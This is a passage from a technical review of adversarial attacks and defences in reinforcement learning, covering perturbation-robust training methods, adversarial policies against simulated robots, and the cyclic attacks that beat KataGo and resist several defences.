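Here $C$ is an upper bound on the loss under attack, $\Delta$ is the acceptable loss, and $\nu$ is a step size. RaC-SA takes $C$ from the bound behind SA-Reg. RaC-Radial uses a new bound, the sum of a RADIAL term and an SA-Reg term. RaC-Mono requires that worst-case return never fall from one update to the next, and uses a bound that combines the ideas of WocaR-RL and SA-Reg. These bounds also give a theoretical reason why adding SA-Reg to other methods tends to help, as researchers had already noticed.

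In practice, the limit is only a guide. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, a tolerance of 20% allows a loss of at most 20 points. Since the constant in the bound is 20,000, an attacker could then change the action probabilities by no more than a tenth of a percentage point on average. If training never gets that low, $\lambda$ will rise to its maximum and stay there, much like a fixed weight. Andam and colleagues chose that maximum by trial and error too. They also leave some terms out of the bound and estimate its constants from recent runs. The RaC-SA policy for Walker2d had a tolerance of 10%, but its score fell by 33% under attack. (The tolerance formally applies to discounted return, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable.)

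The same team's other method, Advis, estimates the worst-case return from runs that the policy has already completed. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, use RADIAL's worst-case probabilities to give each run a weight:

$$\rho = \prod_t \frac{\pi^{wc}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{old}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

If a run contains three good actions, each with a normal probability of 0.5 and a worst-case probability of 0.4, its weight is $(0.4/0.5)^3$, or about 0.51. The weighted average of the returns estimates the return under attack. Training can then maximise this estimate or penalise its distance from the normal return. Advis needs neither the second value network used by WocaR-RL nor the extra runs used by ATLA.

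But over a long run, the weights can shrink to nearly zero or grow extremely large. Advis therefore uses short windows, normalises or truncates the weights, and increases the attack size gradually during training. The estimate is also not the return under any particular attack, because the worst probabilities for different actions may come from different false observations.

### Results against 2,328 attackers

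Both 2026 papers tested each policy against 2,328 learned attackers: 1,296 using PA-AD, 600 using SA-RL and 432 using Robust Sarsa. These came from 776 combinations of attacker settings, each trained with three random seeds. Earlier studies used around 30 to 216 attackers. Testing one policy on one robot took about 1,382 processor-hours.

The papers share their baseline results, so the table combines them. Each entry gives the normal score followed by the lowest average score under any attacker.

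| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 → 4,028 | 3,487 → 859 | 3,114 → 543 |
| RADIAL + SA-Reg | 5,272 → 4,614 | 2,877 → 1,054 | 4,588 → 3,977 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 → −89 | 3,317 → 596 | 6,403 → 185 |
| WocaR-RL + SA-Reg | 4,786 → 4,397 | 3,147 → 1,151 | 4,800 → 4,444 |
| ATLA | 5,401 → 343 | 3,261 → 869 | 6,132 → 222 |
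| PA-ATLA | 4,294 → 1,934 | 3,106 → 615 | 5,781 → 1,624 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 → 4,802 | 2,276 → 1,074 | 5,763 → 3,866 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 → 3,728 | 2,617 → 1,487 | 5,585 → 4,644 |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 → 4,670 | 2,782 → 1,157 | 4,434 → 1,603 |
| Advis | 4,781 → 4,111 | 2,600 → 1,569 | 4,627 → 2,155 |

The clearest result is that combining methods helps. Adding SA-Reg to RADIAL or WocaR-RL raised the lowest score on all three robots, by thousands of points on Walker2d. The results for WocaR-RL and ATLA alone are a somewhat unfair test of those methods, because the published WocaR-RL already includes an SA-Reg penalty and the best version of ATLA has both SA-Reg and a memory.

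RaC was less consistent. RaC-SA was far better than SA-Reg on Walker2d, but on Hopper it scored slightly lower under attack and 1,280 points lower without one. RaC-Radial did worse than plain RADIAL on HalfCheetah, and RaC-Mono did much worse than WocaR-RL with SA-Reg on Walker2d. On Hopper, even the best method lost about 40% of its score. RaC also remained sensitive to its settings. Under the Robust Sarsa attack on HalfCheetah, RaC-Radial scored 4,680 with a tolerance of 20% but only 888 with the stricter tolerance of 10%. The table uses the best tolerance for each robot.

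Advis had the highest worst-case score on all three robots in its own paper, which didn't include the combined methods. When those methods and RaC are included, Advis leads only on Hopper. Its protection also weakens when attacks are larger than those it trained for. On Walker2d, doubling the perturbation budget cut its lowest score under the Robust Sarsa attack from 3,190 to 910.

These comparisons have other limits. Andam and colleagues compared their methods with their own re-implementations of everyone else's, using small networks with two layers of 64 neurons. For each method, they trained many policies, ran the full set of attackers on the most promising ones, and reported the best. Using the same attackers to choose and score a policy probably makes the scores somewhat too high. All three tasks use simulated robots with at most 17 sensor readings, so the results may not carry over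 to policies that take images as input. Neither paper's results table includes an undefended PPO policy.

The re-implementations uncovered problems in earlier code. The original SA-Reg code sometimes searches for the worst observation by following a gradient. The gradient is zero at the true observation, so the search needs random noise to start. A bug reduced this noise to almost zero early in training, and the bug carried over into most later codebases. RADIAL's code also used a different objective from the one in its paper.

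### Why weak tests overstate robustness

A learned attacker can fail because the policy is robust or because the attacker trained badly. To see how much the attacker's settings matter, Andam and colleagues trained PA-AD attackers with 432 combinations of settings against each of six defences and identified the strongest 5% for each. These groups overlapped little, and settings that worked well against one defence were often ineffective against another, so a tester has to tune the attacker separately for each defence.

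If only 1% of attacker settings expose a weakness, a test with 30 randomly chosen settings has a 26% chance of finding it. With 216 settings, the chance is 89%. Testing more attackers may partly explain why SA-Reg's lowest score on Walker2d was 2,908 in the 2021 paper but 401 in the 2026 papers, though the policies and code also differed. The worst failures seem to have come from a small minority of attackers. SA-Reg did worse than Advis on Walker2d when scores were averaged over the worst 1% or 2% of attackers, but better when they were averaged over larger shares.

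Average scores can hide such failures. In a comparison of five policies, the one with the best mean and median scores across attackers failed catastrophically against a few of them, while another policy had no such failures. Andam and colleagues recommend reporting a policy's lowest score, or its average score against a stated fraction of the most damaging attackers. Thorough testing may not always require trying every attacker setting in the grid. Against a PA-ATLA policy, the best Robust Sarsa attacker from 56 randomly chosen settings came close to the strongest from the full grid.

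To test a defence fully, an attacker also needs access to whatever the defence relies on. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) tested a defence that keeps a list of the states the agent might really be in. The defended agent averaged −159 points against attackers without access to this list and −435 against attackers with access.

### Cautious learning and cautious acting

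That defence, belief-enriched pessimistic Q-learning, starts each episode with a list of every possible state. At each step, the agent crosses off the states that could not have produced the current observation and chooses the action with the best worst-case value over those that remain. It then updates the list to the states that action could lead to. For example, the agent may be in state A or state B, where going left is worth 10 in A and −10 in B, while waiting is worth 2 in A and 1 in B. An ordinary agent that observes A goes left, whereas the pessimistic agent waits.

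The original method uses the same caution when it updates its value estimates. If cautious learning alone made the values robust, the agent could act normally after training and skip the computationally demanding search through possible states. To test this, the 2026 paper added a variant, PB-GT, which acts cautiously during training but updates its values in the ordinary way. The paper then tested each set of values with both cautious and normal acting.

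One test used a grid of 25 cells. The agent loses 1 point per step and 10 for hitting a bomb, and gains 10 for finding gold. Episodes end after 1,000 steps. The attacker could shift the agent's observed position by one cell. The table shows averages over 500 training runs. The last column shows the average of each run's lowest score across 21 learned attackers and the case with no attack.

| Learned values | Way of acting | No attack | Worst case |
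|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 7 | −969 |
| Pessimistic | Cautious | −687 | −744 |
| Pessimistic | Ordinary | −15 | −976 |
| PB-GT | Ordinary | 7 | −950 |
| PB-GT | Cautious | −732 | −848 |

Pessimistic values gave no protection when the agent acted normally. Acting cautiously helped with both sets of values, raising the worst-case score by 100 to 230 points. But it lowered the score by about 700 points when nobody attacked, a loss few users would accept. The agent usually still had three or four cells on its list, some of them next to the bomb, so it often wandered until time ran out.

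Caution helped much more on a continuous version of the grid with smaller attacks. The fully pessimistic agent averaged 3.7 points there without an attack, close to the ordinary agent's 4.1. Against attackers trained for each agent, it averaged 1.3 while the ordinary agent fell to −18.1. Swapping the ways of acting, as before, showed that most of the protection came from acting cautiously, though this comparison covered only five training runs. The list of possible states was essential, since an agent that considered every state near the current observation, without using its history, averaged −28.2.

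In these continuous tests, the agent updated its list with an exact model of how the environment changes, which a real robot would rarely have. For the small grid, the paper suggests but does not test a compromise in which the agent acts cautiously only when its list is still long or its two best actions have similar values.

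## Opponents that win by provoking mistakes

Falsifying a policy's observations usually requires access to its sensors or computer. An opponent in a game can do similar damage using only legal moves, by creating situations that the victim handles badly. Researchers call a policy trained to do this to one particular victim an adversarial policy. The victim's observations are all accurate, so a check for false readings would not detect the attack.

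An adversarial policy also differs from a stronger player because it often loses to opponents that the victim beats, whereas a stronger player would beat most of them. The sign of an adversarial policy is a cycle in which the attacker beats the victim, the victim beats a third player, and that player beats the attacker. The rules of rock-paper-scissors create such cycles, but cycles are more surprising in wrestling or Go, where a better player normally beats a worse one.

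### Robots that won lying down

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) looked for such attackers in simulated contests between two robots. In *You Shall Not Pass*, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line while a blocker tries to stop it. *Kick and Defend* is a penalty kick with a goalkeeper. In *Sumo Humans*, a robot wins by staying on its feet after the other has fallen, and *Sumo Ants* is the same contest between four-legged robots. Each robot observes its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints.

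The victims came from an earlier project that had trained them by self-play against older versions of their opponents for 680 million to 1.36 billion steps. Gleave and colleagues held each victim fixed and used PPO to train an attacker against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as the victim's own training. The attacker had no access to the victim's weights, and its only reward came at the end of each game. Training each attacker took about eight hours on four processor cores.

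In *You Shall Not Pass*, the attacker played the blocker and won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. It lay on the ground in a contorted posture and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched. The attacker in *Kick and Defend* never stood up either. In *Sumo Humans*, where falling means losing, the attacker knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but the attacker won only 62% and 45% of games against the other two victims, less often than normal opponents did.

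Gleave and colleagues tested whether the blocker's postures worked because the runner saw them. They changed the runner's input so that it always showed the blocker in a typical starting position, whatever the blocker was really doing. The table shows how often the blocker won.

| Blocker | Runner sees the blocker | Runner can't see the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

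Seeing its opponent helped the runner against a normal blocker but severely hurt its performance against the attacker. Physical obstruction can't explain the drop, because the attacker used the same policy whether or not the runner could see it.

Behaving strangely is not enough for an opponent to win, either. Opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games in *You Shall Not Pass* and the sumo contests, but 30% to 50% in *Kick and Defend*, where the kicker has to score to win.

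Gleave and colleagues also recorded the activity of the victim's network and fitted a statistical model to its activity against a normal opponent. Under this model, the victim's activity was least probable against the attacker, but only slightly more probable against an opponent that moved randomly. The random opponent rarely won, so unusual network activity alone can't explain the attacker's wins.

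The attack worked poorly on the ants. Gleave and colleagues suggest that this is because an ant observes only 15 numbers describing its opponent's joints, compared with 24 for a humanoid. But an ant is also much harder to tip over, so the comparison doesn't show that the smaller number is the cause.

In *You Shall Not Pass*, training the runner further against the attacker cut the attacker's win rate to around 10%. A new attacker trained against the updated runner then won at least as often as the first one had. It had to use a different method, lying where the runner would trip over it.

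### Training an attacker against KataGo

These robots were clumsy by human standards, so better players might be harder to exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones don't move once placed. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. The opponent captures the whole group by filling its last liberty. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

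KataGo's network estimates which moves are good and who is winning. A tree search uses these estimates to explore possible continuations, and each step is called a visit. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and is superhuman above 128 visits per move.

Their training method, victim-play, replaces self-play with games against a fixed victim:

1. The attacker starts with a small network with random weights and learns only from its own turns, so that it doesn't learn to imitate KataGo.
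2. Before each move, the attacker runs a tree search. It uses its own network for its own moves, but draws KataGo's replies from KataGo's network.
3. Once the attacker wins often enough, it moves on to a stronger victim. It starts with an early version of KataGo, works up to the latest one, and then faces that version with more and more search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

The second step matters because an ordinary search assumes that the opponent chooses moves the same way the searcher does, so it would reject a trap that is easy to escape even if the victim always falls into it. Like the attacker of Timbers and colleagues, this one has grey-box access to its victim. Its model of KataGo is imperfect because it leaves out KataGo's own search. Including that search would multiply the computation by the victim's number of visits.

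### The passing trick

The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early. It secured one corner of the board and scattered stones over the rest, where KataGo was much stronger. Human players would agree that these stones were lost and remove them before counting. Under the computer rules used here, most such stones stay on the board until someone captures them, and empty areas that touch both colours count for neither player. KataGo passed without capturing them, and the attacker then passed too, which ended the game with the attacker ahead on points.

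This attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After KataGo's last move, its network always estimated KataGo's chance of winning at above 99.5%.

KataGo would have won under human rules, so this could be called a technicality. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under these rules and was set to play by them, with its options for human-style play switched off. But it had also trained under many other rules, and the weakness was easy to remove. The attack stopped working when KataGo used 32 visits per move, and a hand-written ban on early passing defeated it completely.

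### The cyclic attack

When Wang and colleagues repeated the training against a KataGo with this ban, the new attacker found a more serious weakness:

1. The attacker places a few stones in one part of the board and lets KataGo surround them. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a closed ring.
2. Over many moves, the attacker builds a second enclosure around the outside of the ring. KataGo could still save the ring by connecting it to other stones or capturing part of the enclosure, but it plays elsewhere.
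3. The attacker fills the ring's last liberties and captures all of it, which usually decides the game.

In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, the attacker began placing the inner stones at move 20 and started the enclosure at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved its ring of stones with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. In games like this, KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, and often until one move before. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay that explains the attack to human players, describes KataGo making small, relaxed moves elsewhere, as Go programs do when far ahead.

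David Wu, who created KataGo, hypothesizes that the cause is the way information about liberties spreads through the network from stone to stone. In a group shaped like a branching tree, the information eventually reaches the ends, but in a ring it comes back round. The network may then count the same liberties repeatedly, which would make the ring look very safe.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the ring shape matters by changing one or two stones to break a ring without changing the best move or the safety of any group. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently, and a few parts of the network's 26th layer responded strongly to the change. The shape itself therefore misleads the network, although this doesn't prove that the network counts liberties twice.

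The table shows the results against the latest KataGo without the ban on passing.

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Training this attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, but less than 2% as many games. Most of the attacker's computing power went to running victims with a lot of search. An earlier version of the attacker, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computing power, won 94% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits and the ban on passing.

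### A weak player with a widely useful attack

The attacker is poor at Go, even though it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. A novice on the research team beat the attacker, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server its rank was about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. It chose its moves as if its human opponents were KataGo. This may have weakened its play, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of humans would have helped much.

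At least two other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, and still using KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies, the attacker won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs.

People can use the attack much more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the game records and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help against a KataGo bot run by someone else, the strongest bot then available on the server. He also beat it after giving it nine free stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai. An attack developed on one program can therefore be used against others that the attacker has no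 way to run.

KataGo's developers responded by adding ring positions to its training, but further attacks succeeded. *Beyond the Board* (Tseng, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences for Go programs and found new attackers that beat each defence.

### Why self-play left the weakness in place

Self-play might rule out such weaknesses, since each copy of the program gains by exploiting the other. It provably does so in idealised versions such as fictitious play, where each player repeatedly works out a best response to the average of the other's past strategies. In a two-player zero-sum game, these averages converge to a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit.

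The proof requires a best response chosen from all possible strategies. In practice, a program changes its play in small steps and tests the changes against near-copies of itself. If both copies misjudge rings, training does not favor building the enclosure that would expose the mistake. The attack also takes more than a hundred moves to succeed, and an unfinished attempt loses. Rings are rare in ordinary games, so training does little to correct the error.

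Self-play can therefore settle at a point where no small change helps either side but a very different strategy would win. Gleave and colleagues call this a local equilibrium. They and Wang and colleagues trained their attackers from random networks, which played very differently from the victim, and this made it easier to find strategies that self-play had missed.

An earlier theory gave another reason for optimism, though a limited one, because an attacker doesn't have to be a strong player. The theory predicted that cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A become rarer in games like Go as players improve. If so, self-play between very strong programs should produce few of them.

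### Would more search fix it?

More search helps KataGo anticipate captures, and with unlimited search it would anticipate all of them. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had made a losing move against an older attacker. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them.

The strongest attacker still won 72% of its games against KataGo at 10 million visits per move, which takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. With only 50 games, the true rate could plausibly be from about 58% to 84%. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits per move and gave it 1 billion visits per move. It chose a losing move in all five.

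Search helps only to a limited extent here because it uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches. If the capture lies beyond those positions, the search still produces the same wrong evaluation. Attackers can also learn to set deeper traps. In games that an older attacker won against KataGo with little search, the capture came on average 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win. In the strongest attacker's wins against KataGo with 10 million visits, the average was 8.4 moves.

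The falling win rates in the table may also overstate the benefit of search, because the attacker had never trained against more than 131,072 visits and its model of KataGo did not include search. Wang and colleagues found five games against KataGo with 1 million visits in which the attacker lost a winning position through a mistake. When they added some of KataGo's search to the attacker's model, the attacker found the right move in all five.

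### Bystanders that cause failures

An attacker may not need to be the victim's opponent. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained neutral agents to make other agents fail. In the strategy game *StarCraft II*, the victims controlled an army that had to defeat another army run by the game, while the attackers controlled neutral units that could not directly harm the victims. In a driving simulator, the attackers controlled other cars on the road.

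The attackers didn't know the victims' rewards and saw only part of what was happening, but they learned at the end of each episode whether the victims had failed. Peng and colleagues trained a recurrent network to estimate a reward for each step from the attackers' partial observations, so that the estimates added up to a score for the final result. The table shows the victims' success rates.

| Victims' task | No attack | Under attack |
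|---|---|---|
| One marine against one | 100% | 4% |
| One colossus against 30 zerglings | 100% | 10% |
| Eight marines against eight | 95% | 8% |
| Mixed army of ten against ten | 96% | 0% |
| Three cars on a motorway | 100% | 12% |
| One car at an intersection | 72% | 28% |

The *StarCraft* victims had trained with neutral units that moved at random, so they had no experience of neutral units that moved with a purpose. Retraining on one map raised their success rate under attack from 0% to 80%, but lowered it from 95% to 35% when there was no attack.

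The driving results are harder to interpret because a hostile car can block the road or cause a crash however well the victim drives. Gleave and colleagues had avoided driving for this reason and kept to zero-sum games. Hiding the neutral agents from the victims, as Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker, would have helped to show whether the victims were confused or obstructed. Peng and colleagues also left open whether their attackers would work on victims trained with a different algorithm.

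### Attacks designed by a language model

An attacker rewarded only for winning gets little guidance on how to win. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) used the language model GPT-4o to write more detailed reward functions. In each of four rounds, GPT-4o proposed four reward functions, the researchers briefly trained an attacker on each, and GPT-4o picked the best as the starting point for the next round. GPT-4o did not play the games itself.

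Their full method, ARCS, then identifies critical moments, when replacing the victim's action with a random one would do the most harm. In *You Shall Not Pass*, forcing random actions at these moments made the victim fail 79% of the time, compared with 57% at randomly chosen moments. The attacker earns a bonus at critical moments when a small change in what the victim observes leads to a large change in what it does. The table shows attack success rates.

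| Task | Reward for winning only | GPT-4o's rewards | Full ARCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sumo Humans* | 37% | 60% | 65% |
| *You Shall Not Pass* | 51% | 80% | 85% |
| *Kick and Defend* | 68% | 87% | 91% |
| Motorway merge | 33% | 53% | 60% |
| Motorway exit | 28% | 51% | 55% |
| Motorway cut-in | 27% | 51% | 54% |

Most of the gain came from GPT-4o's rewards, but the size of the gain is uncertain. The first column is meant to represent the method of Gleave and colleagues, who reported 86% in *You Shall Not Pass*, about the same as full ARCS. The two studies may have used different victims or settings, or the comparison attackers may have trained badly.

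A higher success rate also doesn't necessarily mean that the attacker is better at exploiting the victim's mistakes. GPT-4o's reward for sumo included points for standing upright, moving steadily and controlling the ring, so the attacker may have improved partly by becoming a better wrestler. Playing it against other opponents would help to distinguish general skill from exploitation of this victim. ARCS assumes that the attacker can see the victim's observations and practise against a victim that never changes, and Jiang and colleagues tested it only in simulation.

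## Adversarial training against learned opponents

When an attacker finds a weakness in a policy, the obvious remedy is to train the policy against that attacker. Gleave and colleagues did this with their simulated runner, but a second attacker then beat it in a different way. Iterated adversarial training alternates between training the defender against the current attacker and training a new attacker against the improved defender. The aim is a defender that nobody can beat without a great deal of attacker training.

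### Why a population of opponents helps

This exchange can go on forever without making progress. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player starts by always playing rock, and each round of training produces the best response to the latest policy alone. The player switches to paper in the first round, scissors in the second, and back to rock in the third. After 300 rounds, it still loses every game to an opponent that always plays paper.

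Fictitious play gets out of this loop by responding to the average of all past policies. If the player starts with rock and switches whenever another move is equally good, its first ten policies are rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors, scissors, rock, rock, rock and paper. Each policy on its own is as easy to beat as before. But a player who picks one of the ten at random before every game plays rock 40% of the time and the other two moves 30% each, so the best opponent gains only 0.1 points per game. In this example, the gain after $n$ policies is $1/n$, or 0.01 points after 100.

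Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method from 2017, applies the same idea to games with too many strategies to list:

1. Play every policy in a population against every other, and record the average results in a table.
2. Treat the choice of policy as a move in a small game, and calculate an equilibrium mixture for it.
3. Use reinforcement learning to train a new policy against opponents drawn from that mixture.
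4. Add the new policy to the population, and repeat until new policies gain almost nothing.

If PSRO starts with only rock, it first adds paper. In a game with only rock and paper, the equilibrium is always to play paper, so PSRO adds scissors next. The equilibrium is then to play each move one third of the time, which no opponent can exploit.

In a game like Go, the population might have to be very large. Step 3 also finds only the responses that training discovers. If training never discovers how to surround and capture a ring of stones, the population will lack that attack, and the equilibrium will look safer than it is.

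### What counts as a robust Go program

The most thorough test of adversarial training against learned opponents used KataGo, the Go program that lost to the cyclic attack. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) tested three defences by training new attackers against each. As in the earlier work, the attackers could query KataGo's network but could not access its weights.

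Never losing is too strict a standard for a Go program, because a stronger player can always come along. Tseng and colleagues therefore use three other definitions of robustness, stated formally in the longer preprint of the same title (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024).

A program is human-robust if it makes no game-losing blunders that a person would avoid. In the test for this, a hypothetical all-knowing observer may hand some of the program's decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The program fails if that person, without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately do much better. Losing to a stronger player does not count as a failure, because having the person take over a few moves would not help.

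Training-compute robustness is the smallest amount of computing power needed to train an attacker that wins a given share of games against the victim. Experiments can only give an upper limit, since an undiscovered attack may need less computing power. The definition assumes that the victim's weights are secret, because anyone who has them can win half their games without training by playing a copy of the victim against it.

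Inference-compute robustness is how quickly a program overcomes an attack as it gets more search per move. As a baseline, Tseng and colleagues measured how much search each program needed to beat a copy of itself limited to 512 visits per move. A program lacks this kind of robustness if it needs much more search than that to beat an attacker.

### Training on known attack positions

KataGo's developer began using the first defence in December 2022, initially starting 0.08% of KataGo's practice games from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. As Go players found variants of the attack, the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker stopped working against the retrained versions.

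Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers against the versions from December 2023 and May 2024. The last column of the table gives the computing power used to train each attacker, including any earlier attacker it started from, as a share of that used to train the version of KataGo it attacked.

| Version of KataGo | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
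| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | New cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | New cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

In the gift attack, which doesn't involve a ring, KataGo lets the attacker capture two stones for no good reason, apparently because it predicts that it can capture one back. But the recapture is illegal, because Go has a rule against recreating an earlier board position. Capturing the two stones also revives a group of the attacker's stones that was effectively dead. KataGo had trained under this rule, and one of its network's inputs marks the moves that the rule forbids. Its developer found that older versions also misjudged these positions, so the weakness had probably been there for some time without anyone noticing.

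In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the gift attack and the new cyclic attack to the training. By May, the cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker's at 512 visits from 91% to zero. Tseng and colleagues responded by training the attacker that builds a larger ring. They started from an older cyclic attacker and trained it for another 293 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one V100 graphics processor running for a day), compared with about 41,500 for KataGo itself.

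Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert who had copied the original attack by hand, also learned the new ones. The project's web page, *Positional adversarial training*, reports that Pelrine made the gift attack work only when KataGo did no real search. Pelrine succeeded with the first of the new cyclic attacks at 512 visits, after more than 20 failed attempts. The larger ring was easier to use, and Pelrine beat the December 2023 version with it at 4,096 visits on the third try.

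### Nine rounds of attack and defence

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training the defender and training the attacker for nine rounds, starting from the undefended KataGo and the original cyclic attacker. In each defence round, KataGo played 18% of its practice games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength. In each attack round, the attacker trained against the frozen new defender, first with very little search and then with more.

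Each defender soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the attacker it was training on. It rarely reached 100%, even though these attackers play very poor Go.

The players did not cycle through the same strategies either. Given at least 16 visits, each defender could typically beat all the earlier attackers, and the attackers could beat the earlier defenders. By a lucky accident, the defenders' training data still included games from all previous rounds, so they were in effect training against a population of past opponents. But new attacks kept appearing. Every attacker still captured a ring, but the ring's size and position changed, as did the shape of the stones inside it. A person who can stop one of these attacks can stop all of them, whereas each variant was at least partly a new problem for KataGo.

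The ninth attacker won about 90% of its games against the final defender, after training with 26% of the defender's total training compute. When the defender searched more, the attacker's win rate fell to 59% at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

Tseng and colleagues also trained two attackers that had never played the intermediate defenders. One started from an early attacker that had not yet learned the cyclic attack. It learned a new form of the attack in which it left many of its own stones open to immediate capture (in atari). This attacker won 81% of its games at 512 visits, with 5% of the defender's compute. But it won only 4% at 4,096 visits, and further training brought little improvement.

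The other attacker began its games by passing several times. According to the project page *Iterated adversarial training*, it won 91.5% of games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. When it passed as Black, KataGo could have won at once by passing too, because White receives bonus points for moving second, but a default setting prevented this. Changing the setting stops this attacker, but Tseng and colleagues expect that training with the other setting would have produced a different one.

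A failed attack does not prove that a defender is robust. The attackers from rounds five, six and eight did badly against their defenders, but the ninth attacker beat all of those defenders, even at 4,096 visits. The three earlier attackers had probably got stuck during training or trained too briefly.

### A different kind of network

The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and other strong Go programs had all used convolutional networks, which build up a representation of the board from small neighbouring patches. Such a network might evaluate a large ring badly because no patch contains the whole ring. A vision transformer can combine information from distant parts of the board in a single step, so Tseng and colleagues hoped it would handle rings better.

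They trained a new Go program, built around a vision transformer, only on games it played against itself. They estimate that with 32,768 visits per move it played at about the level of the best professionals. The project page *Vision transformer* reports that it won two of three games against professionals. It lost the other game because of a complicated opening pattern that has troubled other Go programs, but won a rematch in which the same professional agreed to avoid that pattern.

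The original attacker, a weak player, had never played this program before, yet it won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the program at this setting.

This result rules out convolutional networks as the sole cause of the weakness. It is weaker evidence about how much compute an attack needs, because the transformer program had trained for only 563 GPU-days. The attacker had used more than four times as much in total, although its extra training against this victim took less than 563 GPU-days. A much deeper transformer might also do better. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a more likely cause.

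*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* presents another design, ResTNet, which combines convolutional and transformer blocks and is meant to recognise patterns that stretch across the board, including rings. Tseng and colleagues cite a test in which such a hybrid handled known cyclic positions better than a convolutional network of similar size, but was still vulnerable.

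KataGo has since moved to transformers too. According to its training site, the first official release to support them came out in July 2026, and self-play began switching to them in late August. The strongest network on the site is now a transformer. There seems to be no published test of the new networks against trained attackers. The vision transformer lost to a cyclic attack, so the change of architecture alone is little reason to think that KataGo is now safe from such attacks.

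### How much did the defences achieve?

All three defences failed by Tseng and colleagues' standards. An amateur could have avoided the programs' fatal mistakes, usually by capturing the small group inside the ring in time. Each defended program also needed more search to beat its strongest attacker than to beat a 512-visit copy of itself. Tseng and colleagues conclude that attackers have the advantage over defenders.

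This is less clear-cut when compute is considered, because the defences did increase the compute needed for a strong attack. Over the nine rounds, training the defenders took 282 GPU-days and training the attackers took 5,114, about 18 times as much. The ninth attacker and the earlier attackers it was built on took 7,337 GPU-days, compared with 2,223 for the original cyclic attacker, and the ninth attacker still won less than half its games when the defender used a lot of search.

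But the training needed for a successful attack did not rise steadily. The attacker that beat the December 2023 version needed 1,098 GPU-days of extra training, while the one that beat the May 2024 version needed 293. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the earlier attacker trained inefficiently. The atari attacker became effective against the nine-round defender at 256 visits after less training than the original attacker needed against an undefended KataGo.

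The defender has the easier job if it can retrain its program after each new attack, as a Go server might. If the program has to work without updates, or if a single failure would be a disaster, the adversary needs to find only one attack variant that the training missed.

Tseng and colleagues suggest finding attacks more efficiently, so that a defender can train on many more of them, and making the defender learn more from each one. The second approach seems to address the problem more directly, because KataGo had trained on many cyclic attacks without learning what a person learns from one or two. Commenting on Tseng and colleagues' summary of the project, KataGo's developer stressed that the atari attack and the attack on the vision transformer were both still cyclic attacks, and doubted that the differences between variants mean much.

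Tseng and colleagues also mention two methods they did not test, PSRO and DeepNash, as possible ways to discover attacks like this automatically and train policies to resist them. DeepNash learned to approximate an equilibrium in the board game Stratego.

### Is Go an easy case?

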